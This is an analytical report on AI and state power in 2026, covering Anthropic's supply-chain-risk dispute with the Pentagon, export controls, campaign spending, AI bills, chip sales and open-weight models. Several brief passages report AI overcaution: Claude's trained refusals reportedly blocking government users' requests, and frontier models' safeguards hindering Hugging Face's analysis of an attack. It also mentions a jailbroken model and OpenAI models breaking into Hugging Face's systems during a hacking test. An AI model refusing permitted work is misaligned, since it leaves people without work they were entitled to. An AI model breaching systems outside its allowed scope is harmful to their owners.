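American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence, but always ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

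In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, the law may let an official read one person's public posts and buy data on where that person has been, but lawmakers may never have considered software that does this for everybody.

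The Pentagon held that the law already limits what soldiers may do and that a supplier shouldn't add limits of its own. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the operation as the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised concern that the company might disable its software. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

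On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the new term. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president compel companies to supply what the country needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

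Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater".

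Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. Michael emailed Amodei the following morning about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review decisions under one of them, so on 9 March Anthropic sued both in Washington and in California. The laws sound alike, but the differences in their wording mattered a great deal.

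| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Passed after Congress considered attacks on defence systems in 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
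| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. The government supported the designation only with a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the penalties. In it, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the company showed that it can't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

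Lin also found that the government should have heard Anthropic before penalising it, and that Section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott a company. She struck down the designation and blocked both the boycott and Trump's order to federal agencies. But the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, had filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

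Two of the three judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found much the same worry persuasive. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that such restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic decides how the next version behaves, and the Pentagon will need new versions, even if the company cannot turn off a model already installed. Katsas read the 2018 law as covering anyone who manipulates a product so that it won't perform. He accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that they made no difference.

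He also rejected the claim of retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints his reasoning, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept giving it work. The Pentagon acted only after the company refused a contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" requires deception because it takes its meaning from surrounding words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had openly told its customer what it would not allow. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's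 own words describe a different kind of threat.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the judges disagreed about why the government acted, and the timeline alone can't settle that. Anthropic's final refusal and Amodei's public statement came on the same day, so the penalties followed both. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier if Anthropic rejected the term, which supports the majority. By then, though, newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks, and Lin found no earlier mention of a supply chain risk.

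The size of the punishment is better evidence of the government's motive. If the Pentagon feared Claude would fail in battle, it had a reason to remove Claude from military systems, but no obvious reason to stop the housing finance agency from using it or to forbid a company that sells the Army boots from using it for payroll. That fear also doesn't fit well with the NSA and NASA reportedly starting to use Anthropic's Mythos later, in April. The contract dispute therefore explains why the government dropped Claude, but it tried to isolate Anthropic because it was angry at the company.

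Government lawyers later described much milder rules than Hegseth had announced. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under the Section 3252 designation, contractors could even use it as a tool for writing military software. By then, the posts had prompted more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic about the consequences of working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

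The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse thinks it will probably agree to, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the California case, both sides agreed to pause the government's appeal against an earlier, temporary order until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

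### A safeguard that a rival can undercut

Davidson and colleagues hoped that the terms on which companies sell AI to the government would make AI-assisted coups harder. This dispute is the closest real test of that safeguard. It held up in one respect, because a company gave up a large customer to keep a ban on mass domestic surveillance, and a judge protected the company from some of the consequences.

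The safeguard looks weak in other respects. Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce the ban. The Pentagon found another supplier the same day. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a company that openly enforces such terms can also lose its place in the military supply chain. The CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

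None of this shows that officials wanted AI to keep themselves in power. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and an army may want the option of an autonomous weapon for the same reason it wants any other weapon. But officials often interpret the law themselves, at least until someone sues, and secret surveillance is very hard to challenge. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" therefore lets the government's lawyers decide how its AI may be used, instead of deciding that itself.

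The case also didn't divide people neatly by party, despite Trump's language. Anthropic's supporters in the Washington case included the American Civil Liberties Union, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, a taxpayers' group, retired senior officers and Catholic theologians. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google also supported it.

### Export controls as a way to keep laboratories in line

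In October an interviewer asked Emil Michael whether export controls were an appropriate way to make AI companies cooperate, and he said they were. Michael had recently become a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, with responsibility for relations with the laboratories. He added that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

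His example was the June ban on Fable 5. He said Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. He also ruled out any discussion of the company's return to the Pentagon.

Michael described power over foreign access as a way to discipline an American company. This is better evidence than the contract dispute that AI development may become tied to power politics within states, because it shows an official planning to use that power to gain influence over the companies.

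This still falls short of using AI to keep power. Michael wanted companies to withdraw unsafe models, and his job included handling their reports of incidents. Both are reasonable aims for a government, and many of the administration's critics share them. But the same threat would work equally well for an unreasonable request, such as dropping a critic as a customer, and if the company gave in quietly, there would be no court record.

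### Should the public own part of the AI companies?

The government could also gain influence by owning shares in AI companies. In June 2026 Trump talked about taking such stakes, and the press reported that OpenAI had proposed one of 5 per cent.

His administration had already done something similar with chips. In August 2025 it converted about $8.9 billion in grants into a stake of roughly 10 per cent in Intel, the struggling American chipmaker. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. By the four tests, this made Intel's funding more political but barely changed who directed its work.

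A 5 per cent stake in an AI company would probably have the same effect. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion, or about 1 per cent of the federal government's annual revenue, and the government would have to sell the stake to receive all that money. This is far too little to end a government's dependence on its taxpayers, which is the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A 5 per cent shareholder also could not outvote the others.

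The more serious problem is a conflict of interest. A government that owns shares in OpenAI loses money when it delays one of OpenAI's models and makes money when it delays a competitor's. OpenAI might think giving the government that incentive is worth a 5 per cent stake, so a company's offer of shares isn't clear evidence that the state is taking control of it.

As a presidential candidate in 2019, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, proposed that large companies should gradually give at least 20 per cent of their shares to their workers, who would also elect 45 per cent of each board. More recently, he has called for a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. These plans would spread power over companies among many people, whereas a stake held by the Treasury would give more power to whoever runs the government.

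Full nationalisation has had some unexpected sympathisers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said in March 2026 that it might be better if a government project built AGI, though he didn't think this was likely. Officials have come closest to it with Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. That would have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms, but its shareholders would still have owned the company.

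Congress has enacted none of these plans. The Intel deal relied on money Congress had approved for other purposes. So far the American government has found it easier to threaten AI companies, which doesn't require a budget, than to buy or seize them.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would regulate them. In the US, political committees called super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest one focused on AI, Leading the Future, raised $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. It wanted a single, light set of national rules in place of separate state laws. Meta planned to spend about $65 million, mainly on state elections.

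Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, in February 2026, less than two weeks before Amodei's meeting with Hegseth. The group supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safety rules.

Leading the Future copied a method that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry. That industry's main super PAC spent about $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a prominent critic, and the next Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. The super PAC's advertisements hardly mentioned cryptocurrency, and early advertisements from the AI committees also often left out AI. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind a state law on frontier models, and its advertisements attacked his past work for the data company Palantir.

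This makes it hard to tell what effect such spending has. Committees tend to support candidates who would win anyway, so their victories are weak evidence of influence. When their advertisements are about immigration, the results also don't show what voters think about AI. The money may have more effect on politicians who haven't been targeted and want to avoid becoming targets.

Campaign spending is an old way to contest power inside a state. Railways, banks and oil companies have all paid to influence elections. The AI political committees drew on wealth that the technology had produced or was expected to produce, and spending it this way requires no special ability in the models. The committees also opposed one another, which limited what any single company could get.

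### Voters and data centres

On 3 November some voters voted directly on an AI issue. Across 10 states, 41 local measures proposed various restrictions on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Opponents of data centres complained mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. People raise similar objections to quarries and airports. Towns with an angry campaign against a data centre are also more likely to hold a vote on one, so the results don't show that 40 out of 41 American towns would reject a data centre.

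Local opposition to data centres shows that people can stop a powerful industry without a view on superintelligence or China, and without either party needing to gain from the result. The federal government describes data centres as essential to beating a foreign rival, but a resident of a small town may care more about her water supply and can vote to protect it. Ordinary democratic politics limited both the companies and the politicians who want them to build faster.

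### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

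| Proposal | Backers | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harm to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

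Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

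None of these proposals is law. They fit poorly with the theory that politicians judge AI only by relative power. Schiff is one of Trump's best-known opponents, yet his bill would give an agency under the president the power to approve or refuse new models. He may expect his own party to control that agency soon. But a statute would also limit officials, because a company could cite a public rule in response to an official's demand, which it can't do with the secret framework.

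States have enacted more AI regulation than Congress has. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed in December with the bill Bores had sponsored. Both laws mostly require disclosure, and neither lets a governor decide who may use a model.

The federal government responded mainly by trying to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Republican governors were among those who objected. The dispute has largely been between levels of government, with members of both parties on each side.

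### Does public opinion divide by party?

Polls from 2025 show little partisan division over AI itself. In a Pew Research Center survey that June, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Gallup found that 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

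The parties differed more on whether to trust the government to regulate AI. In Pew's surveys, 54 per cent of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to do so effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. The gap may mostly reflect who held office, since Trump was president at the time and people tend to trust a government run by their own party.

These surveys came before the ban on Fable, the fight with the Pentagon and the midterm campaigns, any of which could have changed opinions. Questions about general concern also don't capture disagreements over details. A Republican worried about censorship and a Democrat worried about job losses would both count as concerned but might want very different laws. Still, if one party had already been using AI as an issue against the other, ordinary voters would probably have split over it as they have over guns and immigration.

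### Are technology companies powers in their own right?

In *The Technopolar Moment*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2021, the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that the biggest technology companies had become powers comparable to states. He sees them as much more than targets of political power or lobbyists trying to influence it. They create the digital space in which people shop, work and argue, and they make and enforce its rules. He called such a world "technopolar", by analogy with a bipolar world led by two states.

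Bremmer's main example was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter suspended the accounts of Donald Trump, who was still president. Amazon, Apple and Google then cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters. No court or legislature had ordered any of this. Bremmer thought states would try to regain control, but he left open whether they would succeed, or whether companies would come to rival them and some would eventually displace them.

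Several events of 2026 fit his thesis. Anthropic limited how the world's most powerful military could use a product that the US Secretary of Defense had praised. The government kept working with Anthropic on Mythos while defending its blacklisting of the company in court. In the cryptography dispute, Anthropic and OpenAI held the sort of secret that intelligence agencies usually keep, and the NSA could only ask for a pause.

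Other events show how much less power the companies have than a state. Anthropic withdrew its best model from every customer in the world because of a single letter. When the Pentagon blacklisted the company, it went to court, relying on one branch of the government for protection from another. Data centres need land, water and power lines, and the residents of a small town can refuse them. A company has no police force or territory, and its leaders have no voters who would accept hardship on its behalf.

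Power has also shifted towards the state in Bremmer's own example, the suspension of Trump's social media accounts in 2021. After Trump returned to office in 2025, Meta, X and YouTube paid about $60 million in total to settle his lawsuits over the suspensions. In 2026 he ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Bremmer has since put more emphasis on the fusion of state and corporate power, in *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025). That description fits companies such as OpenAI, which took the Pentagon's contract, better than Anthropic, which sued.

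The companies have bargaining power, but how much depends on how easily a customer can replace them. Hegseth told Amodei, correctly, that he had many other suppliers to choose from. If Claude had been the only capable model, Hegseth would have had to accept Anthropic's terms, force the company to change them, or go without. Competition among AI companies therefore protects the government from any one company's demands. It also helps officials find a company that will do what another has refused.

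## What keeps AI out of full political control?

One argument against AI becoming fully political is that companies pay for most of its development, so politicians can't end it by cutting a budget. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon found a replacement within hours because private investors had already funded several companies that make similar models. AI helps a country mainly when its hospitals, factories and offices use it, and no ministry can simply order them to use it well. Models are easy to copy, so a state that tries to keep them scarce may fail. Companies also want to sell abroad, and governments want the money and influence that foreign sales bring.

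All of this is true to some degree. But governments can decide who gets a technology even if they don't pay for it, so each part of the case needs testing separately.

### Who pays for AI?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend a total of $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, based on their guidance to investors (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*), and roughly four times what the American government spends on all research and development.

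The table compares these plans with some government budgets for AI. The American government figures are requests to Congress, and the years don't match exactly.

| Spender | What the money covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | All capital spending, 2026 | About $220 billion |
| Google | All capital spending, 2026 | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | All capital spending, 2026 | $170 billion |
| Meta | All capital spending, 2026 | $135–145 billion |
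| US Department of Defense | Autonomous systems, fiscal year 2026 | $13.4 billion |
| South Korean government | AI budget, 2026 | About $7 billion |
| US civilian agencies | AI research and development, fiscal year 2025 | About $3.3 billion |

The two American government figures total about $17 billion, which the four companies spend in less than nine days. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because Amazon's total includes warehouses and the table leaves out secret intelligence budgets. But even if the true government figure were five times higher, it would be less than an eighth of what the companies spend in a year.

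The state pays a larger share of AI capital spending in China than in the United States. Analysts at Bank of America estimated that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600–700 billion yuan in 2025, with about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) coming from the government. Private funding therefore limits political control of AI much more in the United States than in China.

Private funding protects a company from politicians who would rather spend the money on something else. In 1993 Congress ended the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, by cutting off its funding after about $2 billion had been spent. Congress cannot cancel a Google data centre this way. A company with its own investors can also choose its research and turn down a customer, as Anthropic did.

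But private funding doesn't protect a company's right to sell what it makes, as the June letter about Fable 5 showed. It may even give a government something to threaten. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how a mining company's bargaining position weakens over time. Before the company digs, it can threaten to go to another country, but afterwards it can't move the mine, so the host government can raise its demands.

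A data centre, like a mine, is hard to move, but it goes out of date much faster. About 65 per cent of Google's investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. A government that demands too much from the owner may keep the building but not get the next generation of chips, so the company always keeps some leverage.

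Private money could also run short. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell to $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. If they or their customers come to need public guarantees, AI will become more political on the funding test, even if no official planned it. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could help finance chips, though she withdrew the remark within a day.

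### Inventing a technology or spreading it

A government that took over the best AI laboratory might not gain much power from it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them first.

Ding thinks a technology such as electricity has its largest effects decades after its invention, when firms in many industries have reorganised around it. By then foreigners know about the invention too, so the advantage goes to the country with the most people who can put it to use. The older theory, which Ding thinks misses this, is that a country gets ahead by dominating a few new industries and collecting the profits while it has a monopoly.

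One case is the rise of the United States between about 1870 and 1914. Germany was ahead in the new science-based industries. Its chemical firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and foreigners went to its universities to learn chemistry. Yet the United States replaced Britain as the leading economy, which suggests that monopolies on new inventions did not decide which country would lead.

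Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, such as the lathes and milling machines that cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. American firms used them to make guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and cars. By 1907, according to figures he cites, American industry was more than twice as machine-intensive as British or German industry. He credits practical engineering education. In 1862, Congress began giving states land to fund colleges that taught practical subjects. The number of engineering schools grew from 6 that year to 126 in 1917. Few of their graduates were great scientists, but they knew the same standard methods and could carry them from one industry to another.

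This is good evidence that a lead in inventions isn't enough, but weaker evidence that diffusion decided the outcome, because the United States also had plenty of coal and iron, a large home market, and high wages that made machines worth buying. Ding's account of Japan slightly strengthens the case for diffusion. Japan dominated memory chips in the 1980s but never overtook the American economy, and he points to the wider use of computers in American industry. Still, a handful of great powers is too few cases to rule out other causes.

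Ding's theory also covers economic leadership over several decades. A country on course to gain that leadership could still lose a war in the meantime, so military leaders who know the theory may still want the best model before an enemy has it.

Diffusion also involves politics. Congress paid for those engineering colleges. In August 2025 the Chinese government published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 per cent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. A government that follows Ding's advice may spend public money on AI for the sake of national power while trying to get as many of its own citizens as possible to use it, rather than rationing it like plutonium.

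### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the effects of AI will take decades to arrive. They call AI "normal" because they think people can stay in charge of it and will adopt it at a human pace. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

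"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and the slower adoption of those products by people and organisations. Each stage has its own delays. For example, the American health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Epic had reported good results, but when outside researchers checked the tool on real patients, it missed two-thirds of the cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Such failures give hospitals good reason to adopt new tools slowly.

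Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies meant to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because these would concentrate power and leave society badly exposed if the restrictions failed. They would rather make society resilient, for instance by helping defenders find and fix software flaws before criminals exploit them.

AI's abilities have improved greatly since then, but adoption has been much more gradual. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 per cent. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37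 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

These surveys measure different things, and a business may count as using AI even if only one employee asks a chatbot about spreadsheets. But their results fit both theories fairly well. About five in six American workers still didn't use AI every day in a year when it solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

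Adoption does seem faster than it was for electricity. In 1900, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. About four years after the release of ChatGPT, a quarter of businesses have taken up AI, although asking a chatbot a question is much easier than rebuilding a factory. AI may also speed up its own adoption. Hospitals are slow to adopt it partly because their old software is hard to change, and an AI agent that can rewrite the software would remove that obstacle. The adoption figures don't yet show this happening on a large scale.

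The gains of 2026 count more strongly against the idea that slow adoption gives governments plenty of time, because some uses of AI need very few adopters. An intelligence agency with a model that finds flaws in a rival's computers can have twenty people using it within a week, whether or not any hospital has bought it. Criminal hackers don't wait for safety trials either. American officials withdrew Fable 5 because they feared hacking, which requires only a few users.

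The arguments of Ding and of Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about the wider economy, but they are much less reassuring about hacking or weapons design. Someone who accepted both points would leave most AI alone and try to control a few dangerous abilities. The American executive order, as written, came close to this, since its official test covers only cyber capabilities.

### Can anyone recall a downloaded model?

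A government can control a dangerous ability only if it can find the people who have it. This is hard with open-weight models, because a downloaded copy runs on the user's own computers, where the developer can't watch it or switch it off.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody knows how far these models have spread, because no central source records who is running them. The available clues suggest that Chinese models have spread widely. On Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers for 15.8 per cent. In September 2025, 63 per cent of new adapted models on the site were based on Chinese ones. Many of these downloads may have led to nothing useful, but any downloaded model could be copied again.

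The law gives governments little help in regaining control of an openly released model. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone modify the software and pass it on. The licence is irrevocable, so Alibaba couldn't simply withdraw its permission if Beijing asked it to.

Open-weight models matter to the balance of power because they are not far behind the best closed ones. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found in July that the leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, depending on the measure. The institute compared Chinese models from mid-April with newer American ones, including Mythos 5. Days after that finding, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which independent testers ranked third on one general index, though Moonshot acknowledged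 that it still trailed the best closed models. The laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released, so a government given access to them might be more than seven months ahead of enemies who relied on models they could download.

In the earlier example of two states, control was worthwhile only if the lead lasted more than 15 months, so a seven-month lead would not justify it.

Falling costs help countries with less computing power to catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If this continues, a task that costs *C* today will cost *C*/13ᵗ after *t* years. A country with a tenth of the leader's budget will be able to afford what the leader can do now after

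ln 10 / ln 13 ≈ 0.9 years,

or about eleven months. The leader's costs fall as well, so it can still run ten times as many copies. That advantage is valuable in a long contest between two teams of hacking agents. It is worth much less if a single copy is enough to find the flaw that shuts down a power grid.

Some American companies also have good reasons to want open-weight models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, the models' safeguards hindered the work because they couldn't distinguish a victim's request from an attacker's. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. For this reason, Uren argues that Washington shouldn't ban foreign open-weight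 models outright.

Governments still have some control over what people can do with a copied model. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least eight of them. Export controls can't reliably keep eight chips from a determined buyer. But serving millions of customers, or training a better model, takes many thousands of chips in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity and are much easier to find.

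Governments can also block new releases. Old copies stay in circulation but become less useful as better models appear. China's October proposal would let officials examine some new models before publication. In July, American officials threatened Chinese developers with sanctions after accusing Moonshot of covertly training on American models' answers. Neither government could end the supply alone, because French and American companies publish weights too. But if all the main producers stopped publishing, open models might fall years behind, instead of the current four to seven months.

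### Chip controls and the 25 per cent deal

American policy on selling AI chips to China has changed direction several times, even though chips should be the easiest part of AI to control. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and the department tightened the limits a year later.

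In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up licensing for most of the world. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely. Most other countries faced caps, which they could raise through strict security measures or an agreement with Washington. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy advanced chips. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of powerful closed models, but exempted open-weight models.

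Chip companies and friendly governments protested. Seven Republican senators warned that the caps would push countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule, but it didn't formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026.

Meanwhile, the administration began to charge chipmakers for permission to sell to China. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from shipping the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, then let sales resume after Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Late that year it allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, in return for 25 per cent.

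Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, told members of Congress on 1 December how he and President Trump had negotiated the government's share of Nvidia's chip sales to China. Trump asked for 50 per cent, Huang suggested 15, and they settled on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). The government collects the 25 per cent as a tariff when the chips, which a Taiwanese company makes, enter the United States on their way to China. The chips may take this route for a legal reason, since the American constitution forbids taxes on exports.

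The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that officials had approved more than 879,000. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The committee's Republican chairman published these figures, so unease about the sales wasn't confined to Trump's opponents.

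Far fewer chips seem to have reached their buyers. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. But Beijing had been restricting imports to make China less dependent on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval.

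On 19 November the American government tightened its chip export rules again to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they couldn't buy. A data centre anywhere in the world may now need a licence for American chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit, while the largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips.

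The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that dealers there will pass them on to China. American companies operating in those countries are largely exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. This is an odd announcement from the agency in charge of export controls, and perhaps a sign of disagreement inside the administration.

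### Commerce limiting politics, or politics using commerce?

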